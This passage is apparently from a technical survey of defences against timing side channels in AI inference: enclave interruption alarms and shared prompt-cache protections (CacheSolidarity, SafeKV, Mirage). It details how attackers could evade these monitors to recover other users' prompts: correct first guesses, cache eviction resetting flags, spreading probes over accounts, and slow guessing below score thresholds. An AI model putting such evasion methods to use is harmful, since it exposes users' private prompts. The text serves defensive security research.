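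In Constable and colleagues' tests, a timer hit exactly the next instruction in about 4% of attempts and in 22% with the most effective interference they tried. At 22%, an attacker would need about 3.8 million attempts on average to step correctly through ten instructions in a row, and would have no direct way of knowing which attempt worked. The protection covered 98% of the instructions in 106 program files used with SGX. It does not try to stop attackers from watching which pages of memory a program uses, so the page-fault method used against the digit classifier would still work.

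An enclave could also use the handler to count interruptions, which would be simpler and more accurate than inferring them from a homemade clock. Constable and colleagues suggest a similar use for Varys, an earlier tool that looks for frequent interruptions. But an alarm based on this count would again need a limit, and an attacker who stole a little information in each run could stay below it.

AEX-Notify also slows some attacks rather than stopping them. In *AEX-NStep*, Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) recovered a six-letter test secret from an enclave with AEX-Notify switched on, but this took eight hours instead of less than a second.

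### The check for single-stepping in Intel TDX

The TDX module, trusted Intel software that sits between the host and an Intel TDX virtual machine, watches for single-stepping so that the customer's program doesn't have to. According to Dutly and colleagues, the module checks how much progress the virtual machine has made between two interruptions and switches to a prevention mode if there has been too little. From then on, when an interruption arrives, the module lets the virtual machine run a random number of further instructions before giving control back to the host. The host should then be unable to tell exactly how far the program has got.

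Harmless interruptions that happen to come close together, such as those from a timer and a network card, could presumably trigger the same response. This would be a minor problem because the virtual machine keeps running and the host only waits slightly longer. As with GPUGuard on shared GPUs, false alarms are easier to accept when the automatic response is mild.

Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth found in 2024, according to Dutly and colleagues, that a malicious host could defeat both the check and the prevention mode. They suggested that a design like AEX-Notify might protect TDX better.

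### How much time an alarm buys

An alarm based on slowdown or interruptions limits how fast a secret can leak but doesn't stop the leak. Jiang and colleagues' attacks on an encryption routine with a 256-bit secret illustrate the delay. An ordinary page-fault attack recovered 97.9% of the bits from nine runs but caused about 832 interruptions per run, compared with 2.4 normally. A version spread over more runs targeted one bit per run and repeated each measurement nine times, so it needed 2,304 runs. It recovered 85.5% of the bits with only about three interruptions per run.

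A monitor that forced the attacker to use the slower method would have multiplied the number of runs by 256, to 2,304. But each run took only 5.67 milliseconds, so the total running time would have been about 13 seconds, not counting restarts.

The most that can leak in an hour without raising an alarm is

L = r × k × c

where r is the number of runs per hour, k the number of interruptions that an attacker can add to a run unnoticed, and c the most bits that one interruption can reveal. The alarm limit affects only k. If harmless interruptions force the operator to set k at one or more, L can't be zero.

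The operator can also reduce r. If the program accepted only 100 runs an hour, the 2,304 runs would take 23 hours, and replacing the key every few hours would leave the attacker with a small part of each key. But the program would need a reliable way to enforce that limit, because a host that can restart an enclave with old records can also reset its count of runs.

The alarm can protect a prompt better than it protects an AI model's design and weights. The design and weights are the same in every run, and a company can't replace them every few hours, so a slow attacker can continue until they have everything they need. A prompt normally passes through the model only once, so the alarm limits how much of it can leak, not only how fast, provided the host can't make the program process the same prompt again.

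Each interruption may reveal a lot, as in the page-fault attack on PowerInfer, which needed to observe a prompt only once. An operator who doesn't know how much each interruption reveals can't turn a limit on slowdown into a limit on leaked text.

### Protection for AI models in practice

Déjà Vu remains a research prototype. It depends on Intel's hardware transactions, which Constable and colleagues describe as deprecated and scarce, and its developers had stopped maintaining the code by the time Jiang and colleagues contacted them. Varys became part of a commercial product. AEX-Notify is now in Intel's SGX specification, and many older processors can get it through a microcode update. Linux added support in version 6.2, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2*, but developers still have to enable it for each enclave.

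Confidential computing is becoming common. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organizations used it in production and 57% said their organizations were testing it. The reported uses included running AI models. It is unclear how many of these AI services use AEX-Notify or any alarm of their own. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token text generation as an open problem.

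Large language models usually need a GPU, and the services that protect them tend to use confidential virtual machines rather than SGX enclaves, so AEX-Notify doesn't apply. The closest equivalent on Intel processors is the TDX check, so the 2024 result matters more for language models than the work on SGX. The customer's program also has few ways to monitor the GPU, because NVIDIA's confidential modes don't support profiling.

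For a smaller model that does run in an SGX enclave, AEX-Notify is probably the best place to start, and a count of interruptions can be added to it. The customer can use attestation to check that AEX-Notify is on and whether the host has disabled hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Dutly and colleagues say that disabling hyperthreading would make their attack harder, but the setting applies to the whole machine and slows everything on it.

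## Watching who reuses entries in a shared prompt cache

An attacker who probes a prompt cache has to infer hits from response times, but the server can record which entries each request reused and whose request created them. Entries leak information between users only when one user reuses what another created, so this record covers every event that could cause such a leak. Two detectors use it. CacheSolidarity compares the user who created an entry with the user who reuses it. SafeKV first checks the content of an entry, then monitors how many different users reuse it. Both respond by limiting reuse of the entry, so a false alarm slows some answers but doesn't block any users.

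### How CacheSolidarity flags an entry

The March 2026 paper on CacheSolidarity is now titled *PrefixWall* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) and uses a new name for the same system.

CacheSolidarity adds two fields to every cache entry, which on its vLLM server is a block of 16 tokens. One field records the owner, the user whose request created the entry, and never changes. The other is a flag that is initially off. When another user's request hits the entry but none after it in the owner's prompt, the system turns the flag on. After that, users can reuse the entries that follow only if they own them.

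Pennas and colleagues illustrate this with three users whose prompts are alike except for private details such as names.

| Request | Sender | Entries reused | What CacheSolidarity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User 1 | None | Records User 1 as the owner of every new entry |
| 2 | User 2, with a different name | The first two | Flags the second entry and stores the rest of the prompt under User 2 |
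| 3 | User 1, following up | The first two and User 1's own entries after them | Allows it, because User 1 owns what follows the flag |
| 4 | User 3, with a third name | The first two | Stops reuse at the flag and stores the rest under User 3 |

User 3's name was different from User 1's, so the fourth request would have missed the cache after the second entry even without the flag. The flag matters if User 3 guesses User 1's name correctly. The server has the matching entry in memory but processes the name again, so a correct guess takes as long as a wrong one. User 2 can still reuse their own entries, although these also come after the flag.

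Spreading the guesses over several accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the rule applies to everyone except the owner. The system also only has to find where two users' prompts diverge, without identifying which part of a prompt is private.

### Guesses that get past it

CacheSolidarity does not protect a secret from a correct first guess. If User 2 had typed User 1's name on the first try, no flag would have stopped the reuse, and the fast answer would have confirmed the guess. The chance of this is 1% if the secret is one of 100 equally likely names, and 50% if it is a yes-or-no answer to a medical question.

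This gap seems to allow the attack that Addagada describes, in which one request confirms whether someone has asked about a particular bank account. The attack is more likely to work on a template that few people use, because it may have no flag yet. Once two customers have asked about different accounts, there is a flag just before the account number, and an outsider's first guess will look like a cache miss. Treating every entry as flagged from the start would close the gap, but Pennas and colleagues reject this because it would amount to giving each user a separate cache.

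Attackers may also be able to make more than one first guess. The flag is part of the cache entry, so it disappears when the server deletes the entry to free memory. If the victim then sends the same text again, the new entry starts without a flag. A coding agent resends its whole conversation at each step, so an attacker could flood the cache with unrelated requests between steps and try a new guess after each step. Pennas and colleagues did not test this attack, which would work best on a conversation that no other user's prompt resembles, since other users' requests would soon restore the flag.

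The first entry of a prompt is also unprotected, because there is no earlier entry to flag. A prompt that begins "My name is" has its secret in that entry. Pennas and colleagues consider this a limited risk because the timings of hits and misses on a single entry overlapped even on the largest model they tested, with 13 billion parameters, and because commercial services often cache only much longer prompts. The timings may not overlap on larger models, where the difference between hits and misses is greater.

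Their analysis shows that, outside these two cases, every guess by a non-owner is a miss unless the victim's entry is deleted and recreated in the meantime.

### Switching protection off when timing reveals little

Limiting reuse costs time, and there is no point in doing it when an attacker can't tell a hit from a miss. CacheSolidarity therefore has a component called the Activator, which compares the recent TTFTs of hits and misses. It estimates a smooth curve for each, showing how common each response time is, and calculates how much the curves overlap:

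overlap = ∫ min(f_hit(t), f_miss(t)) dt

Here f_hit and f_miss are the two curves. The overlap is 0% if hits and misses never take the same time and 100% if their times are distributed identically. CacheSolidarity limits reuse while the overlap is below a threshold the administrator chooses, and allows full sharing while it is above.

The invented figures below sort response times into three groups, so the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each group.

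| Response time | Hits, quiet server | Misses, quiet server | Smaller share | Hits, busy server | Misses, busy server | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 10% | 10% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 10% | 70% | 10% | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Overlap | | | 40% | | | 95% |

With a threshold of 60%, protection would be on when the server is quiet and off when it is busy.

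An administrator can translate the threshold into something more meaningful. If hits and misses are equally likely, the best an attacker can do with one probe is to be right with probability

1 − overlap / 2

This gives 80% on the quiet server and 52.5% on the busy one. At an overlap of 60% it gives 70%, so a seemingly moderate threshold of 60% would switch off protection while a single probe could still be right almost 70% of the time.

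Repeated probes make the threshold harder to choose. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* reports tests that timed pairs of requests, one uncached and one cached, on a live vLLM server with real users. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs with no added load, and in 63.3% when two programs sent a steady stream of other requests. Even at the lower rate, a majority vote over nine pairs would be right about 80% of the time if the pairs are independent. The threshold therefore has to be considerably higher than the accuracy of a single probe would suggest, at least if attackers can repeat their measurements.

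The same tests also suggest that measuring the overlap between requests directly, as the Activator does, is safer than using the request rate as a shortcut. The tests used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well timing separates hits from misses. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.650 without added load and 0.531 when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, but it rose again to 0.574 when they overlapped with all of it. More load did not always reduce leakage, and the paper explicitly does not recommend load as a defense.

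An attacker could try to switch protection off by sending bursts of requests that slow everyone down. Pennas and colleagues make this harder by using a sliding window of many users' requests, so a brief burst has little effect. CacheSolidarity also keeps recording owners and flags while protection is off, and the flags apply as soon as protection resumes. A sustained flood of requests could still work, but it would be easy to notice.

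A single overlap figure for the whole server may hide differences between prompts. If most requests are short, their hits and misses will take similar amounts of time, even though a long shared document still produces an obvious timing gap. An administrator can fix this by calculating the overlap separately for several ranges of prompt length.

### Security, speed and harmless flags

In the security test, one user sent a public prompt that contained one secret. An attacker then tried 20 values for the secret, and the ninth was correct. On an unprotected server, the ninth request was visibly faster, and its whole prompt was in the cache. With CacheSolidarity, all 20 requests looked the same. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but the test didn't cover either of the known gaps, because it used one secret and the attacker's first guess was wrong.

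For the broader speed tests, Pennas and colleagues built five workloads from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and masked and replaced sensitive words to imitate prompts from different people. In each workload, ten users, including an attacker, sent 100 requests each. The researchers kept protection on and sent one request a second, a rate at which the leak is easy to exploit.

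CacheSolidarity's average time to first token (TTFT) was within about 5% to 10% of ordinary sharing. Compared with separate caches for each user, it achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency. Its advantage was clearest when users sent prompts similar to each other's but never repeated their own. Separate caches then produced no hits, while CacheSolidarity stayed close to unprotected sharing. The checks took only 0.007 milliseconds per request, so almost all of the slowdown comes from work the server has to repeat.

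Pennas and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. If every flag counts as an alarm, the rate would be very high, because CacheSolidarity flags an entry the first time a second user reuses it, even if the reuse is innocent. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that the rate of reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% in three public collections of prompts. A flag is therefore no evidence of an attack, and the user who triggered it is usually just the second person to use a template.

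A better measure is how much honest users have to recompute because of flags. Two users who send the same prompt cause no problem, because the flag is on the last entry and a third user can reuse everything before it. The problem arises when prompts diverge early. Suppose Users 1 and 3 work with the same 2,000-token instructions, and User 2's prompt shares only the first sentence. If User 2 comes second, the flag goes near the beginning, and User 3 has to recompute almost all of the instructions. The five workloads may understate this problem, because they consist largely of variants of the same prompts with different private details. An attacker could also force this recomputation to slow down other users.

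An operator could measure the extra work the flags cause by logging every request that stops at a flag, along with the number of matching tokens that were in the cache but off limits. That number would be zero for most requests and large for the rest, so an average alone would hide the large values.

### SafeKV decides what to share by its content

SafeKV, designed by Chu and colleagues, starts by making each new entry private, so only its creator can reuse it. The system then checks the text and makes the entry shareable if it finds nothing sensitive.

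The first of three checks looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and for terms on a list the operator maintains. The second uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to find sensitive text that has no fixed pattern. In the third, used for uncertain cases, the model already serving users judges the text together with the earlier conversation. The first two checks settle more than 92% of requests. On average, the first takes about 0.1 milliseconds and the second up to 125 milliseconds. The third takes longer. Users don't wait for any of them, because the server answers while the entry is still private.

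In the 2025 version, Chu and colleagues estimate the risk of sharing a sensitive entry by multiplying the shares that the three checks miss:

0.63 × 0.04 × 0.29 ≈ 0.007

These are upper limits from their tests, from which they calculate a combined risk of less than 3%. Multiplying them is valid only if text that gets past one check is no more likely than other text to get past the next. This seems optimistic, because an unusual way of writing an account number, or a private detail that only a colleague would recognize, could easily get past all three.

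Detectors can miss sensitive items of types they weren't built to recognize. One compact model was 99.44% accurate in its published evaluation but found only 33.43% of items from 16 such types. Chu and colleagues chose Llama-3.2-1B because it found nearly all of these items, but it could also miss items of other unfamiliar types.

Because these mistakes are unavoidable, SafeKV keeps monitoring an entry after making it shareable. Yan and Zhang criticize SafeKV for labeling content while ignoring attackers' behavior. They are right about private entries, which honest users can't share no matter how they behave, but they overlook the monitoring of shareable entries.

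### The reuse diversity ratio

SafeKV monitors each shareable entry with a number that the revised version of the paper, from February 2026, calls the reuse diversity ratio:

ratio = distinct users / hits

SafeKV counts the hits on a cache entry over a recent period and the distinct users who caused them, then divides users by hits. If one prober causes 200 hits, the ratio is 0.005. If 180 people cause 200 hits on a popular template, it is 0.9. When the ratio meets a certain condition, SafeKV makes the entry private again, so only its creator can reuse it.

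The paper contradicts itself about that condition. In the latest version, from February 2026, the safeguard triggers on a high ratio in the section that introduces it, but on a low ratio in a later section and in the description of the experiment that tested it. The two rules would catch very different things. The limits in this table, 0.05 and 0.5, are invented.

| Activity on one entry | Users | Hits | Ratio | Alarm if below 0.05 | Alarm if above 0.5 |
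|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prober | 1 | 200 | 0.005 | Yes | No |
| One honest agent that keeps resending its conversation | 1 | 200 | 0.005 | Yes | No |
| Popular template | 180 | 200 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Attacker with 200 accounts, each used once | 200 | 200 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Prober who sends one request per measuring period | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

A low threshold catches an attacker who uses a single account. It also flags an honest agent, but this is harmless if the agent's user created the entry, because the creator can still reuse it. An attacker with many accounts can easily evade it, and Chu and colleagues list spreading probes over several identities among the attacker's options.

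A high trigger would catch that attacker but miss the simple one. It would also be unusable by itself, because every entry has a ratio of 1 after its first hit and popular templates stay near the top of the scale. The 2025 version partly addresses this by treating a rising ratio as suspicious only if the entry previously had about one user. That would avoid flagging a template that has been popular for weeks, but not a document that a company has just sent to all its staff.

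The experiment fits the low trigger better, since it involves one attacker repeatedly requesting the same prefix. In the paper's discussion, however, Chu and colleagues warn that a sensitive setting could reduce reuse of harmless popular prefixes. This fits the high trigger, since a low one would mostly leave those prefixes alone. Anyone who builds a similar monitor will have to choose, and it might be reasonable to use both rules, with a minimum number of hits for each and the history check for the high one, but this combination would need its own tests.

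### What the safeguard did in tests

Chu and colleagues tested the safeguard by assuming that the three checks had wrongly made a sensitive entry shareable. The attacker requested the target prefix throughout the test and used TTFT to distinguish hits from misses. The AUC, calculated in 5-second windows, stayed high without the safeguard, but fell to about 0.5 and stayed there once the safeguard was triggered.

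This is a strong result for requests made after the trigger, because a private entry gives other users no hits to measure, but it doesn't protect earlier requests. An attacker who needs only one clear answer, such as whether someone has uploaded a known document, could get it before the ratio changes.

The length of the window also determines how slowly an attacker must probe to avoid detection. If the safeguard counts hits over five seconds, an attacker who probes every six seconds never causes more than one hit per window. The ratio is then 1, the same as for an entry that one honest person has used once. A longer window would catch slower attackers but respond later to fast ones, so an operator may need to use windows of several lengths.

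Attacks that guess many different values, such as PromptPeek, pose a bigger difficulty. Each wrong guess hits the template before the secret and then misses. The entry with the secret may register only one hit, when the attacker guesses correctly, while the repeated hits accumulate on the template, which honest users also hit.

If one attacker sends 200 guesses that begin with the popular template, which has 180 users and 200 hits, the ratio becomes 181/400, or about 0.45, far above the low limit of 0.05. To push it below that limit, the attacker would have to send more than 3,420 guesses in one measuring period, whereas PromptPeek needed an average of 212 per token. The attack is harder to detect when the template is busier, and making the template private would stop the guessing only by denying everyone else the use of the cache. The ratio is suited to detecting an attacker who returns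 many times to the same complete text, which is what the experiment tested.

Chu and colleagues report that the full SafeKV system stopped 94% to 97% of timing attacks in their tests. In conversations with sensitive details added, giving each user a separate cache increased time to first token (TTFT) by 50.41% on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, while SafeKV increased it by 11.74%. On DeepSeek-R1, separate caches increased TTFT by 118% and SafeKV by 34.28%. SafeKV also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. When all requests began with the same prompt of about 8,000 tokens, SafeKV was slightly slower than a simpler method designed for that case, which shares only the system prompt.

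These figures combine the content checks with the safeguard, so they don't show the safeguard's overhead alone. Chu and colleagues don't report how often the safeguard makes a harmless entry private. An operator would have to measure that on ordinary traffic and count separately how often the content checks keep harmless text private, because the two errors need different fixes.

### Telling the users apart

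CacheSolidarity and SafeKV both depend on the user identifier attached to each request. If an application or gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account, and the model server receives only the account's name, neither system can tell the attacker from the victim. CacheSolidarity would treat the attacker as the owner of the victim's entries and let the reuse continue. SafeKV would let the attacker use the victim's private entries, and its ratio would count all those customers as one user.

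The application therefore has to pass on an identifier for each of its customers. It should take the identifier from the customer's login, not from a part of the request the customer can edit, because an attacker could otherwise enter someone else's identifier and be treated as the owner of that person's entries. The identifier also has to stay the same between sessions. If it changed with every visit, returning customers would lose access to their private entries, and SafeKV would count one person as many.

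## Counting guesses beneath a shared prompt prefix

SafeKV's ratio can detect an attacker who keeps requesting one complete text, but many attacks on prompt caches try different texts that begin the same way. Yan and Zhang's Mirage counts how many different continuations an account has tried after the same sensitive prefix, whether or not they hit the cache. When the count gets too high, Mirage keeps using the cache but delays the answers, so a correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.

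### Why guessing takes many continuations

A secret with 1,024 equally likely values holds 10 bits of uncertainty, because ten yes-or-no answers could single out the right value. If a secret holds H bits and each probe reveals at most C bits, an attacker who wants to be certain needs at least

k ≥ H / C

probes. Yan and Zhang also give a version for an attacker who accepts some errors:

k ≥ [H − h(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)] / C

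Here e is the accepted error rate, M is the number of possible values, and h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. If there are 1,024 possible values and each probe reveals one bit, the attacker needs at least 10 probes to be certain and at least 9 to be right 90% of the time.

A cache probe tests a single continuation, so a wrong guess rules out only one of the 1,024 possible values. On average, the first guess yields about 0.01 bits of information, and finding the right value takes about 512 guesses. Ten probes would be enough only if each one ruled out half of the remaining values.

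Attackers can reduce the number of guesses by guessing a long secret piece by piece. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered a test secret of eight words, each from a known list of four. There were 65,536 possible combinations, or 16 bits, but the attack needed only 32 tests, four for each word. The theoretical minimum is 16 tests.

The argument doesn't help with secrets that have few possible values. Mirage's default settings let one guess through without a delay, and Yan and Zhang put the chance that this guess reveals the secret at p, the probability of the likeliest value. Sun and colleagues use a formula that also counts a final guess made without a probe, which gives

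chance of success ≤ (undelayed guesses + 1) × p

This is double the chance of a correct first guess against CacheSolidarity. It is 2% for one of 100 equally likely names and 100% for a yes-or-no answer, because a clear miss on "yes" means the answer is "no".

One guess is also enough to check whether someone has used a known text, and later probes of that text would reveal little. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, therefore object to any defense that lets the first probe through.

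### How the score works

Mirage splits each prompt at a fixed point into a sensitive prefix and a continuation. It converts the whole continuation into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes, and checks whether that hash is new beneath the prefix. It then updates a score:

new score = old score × 0.995^t + w × n

Here t is the number of seconds since the last request, and n is 1 for a new continuation and 0 for an exact repeat. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how sensitive the prefix is. Mirage delays the answer if the new score is above a threshold (1 by default).

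With a weight of 1, the first continuation raises the score to exactly 1, so its answer isn't delayed. A second continuation immediately afterward raises the score to almost 2 and triggers the delay. If the account then sends nothing new, the score falls back to 1 after

ln(1/2) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

Until then, Mirage also delays exact repeats beneath that prefix. The score has an upper limit, so the delay can't last for hours after a flood of guesses stops.

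Because the split point stays fixed, the count doesn't reset when an attacker finds the first word of a secret and starts guessing the second. Mirage stores the score in ordinary memory, separate from the prompt cache, so the score survives when the server clears the cache, unlike CacheSolidarity's flags. Tracking 10,000 prefixes took only about 35 megabytes, and each decision took 6.4 microseconds.

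The weight is harder to get right. The prototype set it using lists of names, medical terms and other sensitive words, and a prefix misclassified as harmless would get a weight of 0 and no protection. Yan and Zhang recommend giving every prompt on a private service a weight of 1, with exceptions for known public templates. They argue that this is safe for honest users because Mirage only monitors them until they exceed the threshold. Their argument therefore depends on how often honest users exceed it.

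### Making a hit look like a miss

The delay takes place in the gateway, the program that passes the model's answers on to users, so the GPU can continue with other work. To decide when to release an answer, Mirage fits a straight line to the TTFTs of recent requests that missed the cache completely:

expected TTFT = a + b × L

L is the length of the prompt in tokens. Mirage adds an allowance r, which covers all but the slowest 3% of recent misses, then a margin of 20% and a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds:

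release time = 1.2 × (a + b × L + r) + random delay

An answer that is ready before the release time has to wait, while one that is ready later goes out immediately.

Suppose a miss on a 1,000-token prompt normally takes 150 milliseconds and r is 30. Without the random part, the release time is 216 milliseconds. If a hit produces its first three tokens after 60, 85 and 110 milliseconds, Mirage sends them after 216, 241 and 266. It delays every token by the same 156 milliseconds, because holding back only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst and reveal the delay.

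An ordinary miss that is ready after 150 milliseconds is also held until 216. Yan and Zhang tried picking the release time at random from the range of recent misses. This reduced the average delay from 35 to 10 milliseconds, but a classifier could then separate hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for the standard method (0.5 is chance).

PromptPeek and OptiLeak use the order in which answers return, so Mirage also groups simultaneous answers beneath a delayed prefix and releases them in random order. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) detects hits from the time they save for other requests waiting behind them, which Mirage doesn't hide.

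### Tests against three attacks

Yan and Zhang added Mirage to SGLang and tested it on 500 medical consultations assembled from public lists of names and conditions. EarlyBird, the attack by Song and colleagues, had to find the next token among 467 candidates. InputSnatch, another attack, had to find a name and a condition, each from a list of 500. OptiLeak used the order of the answers to search for sensitive tokens, down to the 10,000th most likely candidate.

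| Model | Attack | Success without protection | Success with Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | EarlyBird | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| | InputSnatch | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| | OptiLeak | 68.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | EarlyBird | 33.4% | 0% |
| | InputSnatch | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| | OptiLeak | 81.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | EarlyBird | 6.2% | 0% |
| | InputSnatch | 0% | 0% |
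| | OptiLeak | 67.6% | 0% |

EarlyBird's 0.2% success rate is one success in 500, about what random guessing among 467 candidates would achieve. The server handled one request at a time, which gives the attacker the clearest timing. Yan and Zhang also tested the order-based attack with 16 requests running at once, and it failed on all 120 targets. All three attacks try many candidates, so Mirage delays nearly all of their guesses.

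Separate caches for each user stopped the attacks about as well, but made the GPU repeat work. In a test where 64 users shared one sensitive prefix and sent 16 requests a second, TTFT was 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 611 with Mirage, compared with 542 without protection. Mirage was delaying answers during this test, so it can be much faster than separate caches on a busy server even when it treats harmless users as attackers. At eight requests a second, TTFT was 86 to 91 milliseconds in all three setups.

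Yan and Zhang measured a harmless first visit to a sensitive prefix on the Llama model to show that Mirage delays answers only when necessary. The median time to first token was 150 milliseconds, compared with 149 without protection. The same request took 418 milliseconds during an attack. A version that delayed every sensitive request took 417 milliseconds even for the harmless first visit.

### Attackers who know the rules

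Yan and Zhang also tested attackers who knew Mirage's formulas and settings but couldn't see the current score. One attacker timed each candidate 20 times and trained a classifier on the timings. The classifier's AUC was 0.96 on an unprotected server and 0.53 with Mirage.

A second attacker used the timing of the whole answer, including the gaps between tokens. Several classifiers, each given different parts of this timing data, scored between 0.81 and 0.99 without protection. With Mirage, they scored 0.53 to 0.58 on the Llama model and 0.56 to 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Using the gaps alone, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 on the unprotected Llama server, so delaying only the first token would be inadequate.

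Yan and Zhang convert an AUC of 0.53 into a leak of about 0.06 bits per probe (2 × 0.53 − 1). If the first, undelayed probe reveals one bit, a 10-bit secret then requires at least

1 + (10 − 1) / 0.06 = 151

probes. By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.63 means a leak of 0.26 bits, and the minimum drops to 36. A better classifier could lower it further, so these figures describe the attackers tested and don't guarantee a minimum for all attackers.

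### A harmless user's second question

The 150-millisecond result applies only to a first visit. If a user asks one question under a sensitive prefix and a different one t seconds later, the formula gives a score of 0.995^t + 1, which exceeds the threshold however long the user waits.

| Time between the questions | Left over from the first question | Score after the second question | Second answer |
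|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.995 | 1.995 | Delayed |
| 138 seconds | 0.5 | 1.5 | Delayed |
| 10 minutes | 0.049 | 1.049 | Delayed |
| 1 hour | 0.000000015 | 1.000000015 | Delayed |

In practice, a program using standard double-precision numbers would round the remainder away after about two hours. The 138-second recovery time helps only users who repeat a question exactly, because a repeat adds nothing to the score.

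Conversations have the same problem because chatbot applications, like coding agents, typically resend the whole conversation with each message, so Mirage counts every turn as a new continuation. A doctor who asks about a patient's medication and then follows up would receive the second answer late.

Follow-up messages are common. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found that 54% of requests in one production trace from a large cloud provider were single-turn and that the 90th percentile was five turns. Follow-up messages also account for most of the benefit of caching in conversations. *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching* (2026) found that 99.28% of reused cache blocks in chat traces, and 99.96% in agent traces, came from the same session. Mirage would delay many of these hits on private services, even though users who reuse their own text learn nothing about anyone else.

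The release time also increases with prompt length, so a coding agent that resends a growing conversation could wait longer at every step, even if the cache holds nearly all of it.

Yan and Zhang's other tests don't rule out these false alarms. When all users shared one count, Mirage delayed 93% of harmless requests with different continuations, raising their TTFT from 25 to 87 milliseconds. With a separate count for each user, it delayed none, but this was a simulation. Under the formula, that result is possible only if each simulated user sent no more than one different continuation beneath the prefix. Mirage also barely slowed public prompts, but these had a weight of 0, so it never counted them.

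The choice of a threshold of 1 has a similar weakness. On the Qwen model, a harmless cache hit took 44 milliseconds when Mirage allowed one undelayed continuation, 42 when it allowed two and 46 when it allowed three. Yan and Zhang conclude that allowing more than one brings no benefit, but a higher threshold would probably have done better in a test that included follow-up questions.

### Slow guessing

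In an appendix on slow attackers, Yan and Zhang describe the rule differently. They assume that an attacker who waits until the score falls below the threshold can make another guess without a delay. But under the formula, the old score would have to be zero, because the new guess itself adds 1.

Checking the score before adding the new request wouldn't resolve the conflict. A slow guess would then not be delayed, but neither would a second guess made immediately after the first, which Yan and Zhang say triggers the delay.

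A threshold between 1 and 2 would fit both descriptions. At 1.5, Mirage would delay the second question only if it came within 138 seconds of the first. If an account keeps sending a new continuation every t seconds, its score approaches 1 / (1 − 0.995^t). It therefore avoids the delay indefinitely if t is at least

ln(1 − 1/threshold) / ln(0.995)

| Threshold | Undelayed continuations in a quick burst | Shortest steady interval without a delay | Undelayed guesses per day at that interval |
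|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None, apart from rounding | About 12, because of rounding |
| 1.5 | 1 | 219 seconds | 394 |
| 2 | 2 | 138 seconds | 625 |
| 3 | 3 | 81 seconds | 1,068 |

Raising the threshold to 2 would avoid delaying a user who asks a new question every two and a half minutes, but it would also let an attacker make about 625 guesses a day from one account. PromptPeek needed an average of 212 guesses per token, so that could be enough to recover about three tokens a day. Even a threshold of 3 would delay many ordinary conversations, in which messages often arrive less than 81 seconds apart.

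Slow guessing works only while the victim's text remains in the cache. In one test, Yan and Zhang assumed that the text stayed there, that the score returned to zero before each guess, and that the attacker's own guesses left no trace in the cache. The attacker succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Yan and Zhang consider this combination of assumptions unrealistic because other users' requests would push the victim's text out during the long waits.

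Whether that happens depends on the service. Sun and Xiao report in *Where the Savings Go* that providers say they keep cached prompts for anywhere from about five minutes to 24 hours. Five minutes would allow only a few slow guesses, but 24 hours would allow hundreds if the threshold were above 1.

Yan and Zhang advise operators to make the score fall slowly enough to outlast the cached text. For the score to fall from 2 to 1 in five minutes, the decay factor would have to be about 0.9977 per second instead of 0.995. For 24 hours, it would have to be about 0.999992. Slower decay would also make an honest user who had triggered the delay wait longer for normal service.

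Mirage might work better if it didn't count a conversation's next turn as a guess. It could allow each earlier request one continuation without raising the score, and count any others that branch off at the same point. An ordinary conversation grows from its latest message, while an attacker has to return to the same point after each wrong guess. A user who starts several conversations about the same record would still raise the score, and the attacker would gain one free guess at each new position. The rule would need its own tests, including with agents that try several approaches from the same starting point.

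### Semantic caches

Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to semantic caches. Because these caches match questions by meaning, the semantic version counts topics instead of exact continuations. It represents each question as a list of numbers and treats two questions as the same topic if their similarity is above 0.80, where 1 is identical. In the test data, different wordings of one question had an average similarity of 0.835, while an attacker's questions about different topics averaged 0.445.

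The test used 40 medical topics, three models and 100 trials per task. The timing of hits and misses was simulated.

| Attacker's task | Success without protection | Success with Mirage | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether someone asked about a topic | 99.2% | 46.8% to 54.1% | 50% |
| Find the topic among 10 | 96% to 99% | 4% to 13% | 10% |
| Find the topic among 40 | 54% to 62% | 1% to 3% | 2.5% |

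Mirage delayed none of the harmless questions, which included rewordings of one topic and questions on varied topics. This version is more lenient because it allows four topics in quick succession, and its score falls by 2% per second. With these settings, the formula from the previous section gives a safe interval of about 14 seconds. An attacker who asked about a new topic every 15 seconds could cover all 40 in about ten minutes without triggering the delay.

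The result near 50% in the table's first row probably applies only when earlier questions have already triggered the delay. A single question on a new topic shouldn't trigger it, so an attacker who asked only that question should get a clear answer.

### Why each account has its own count

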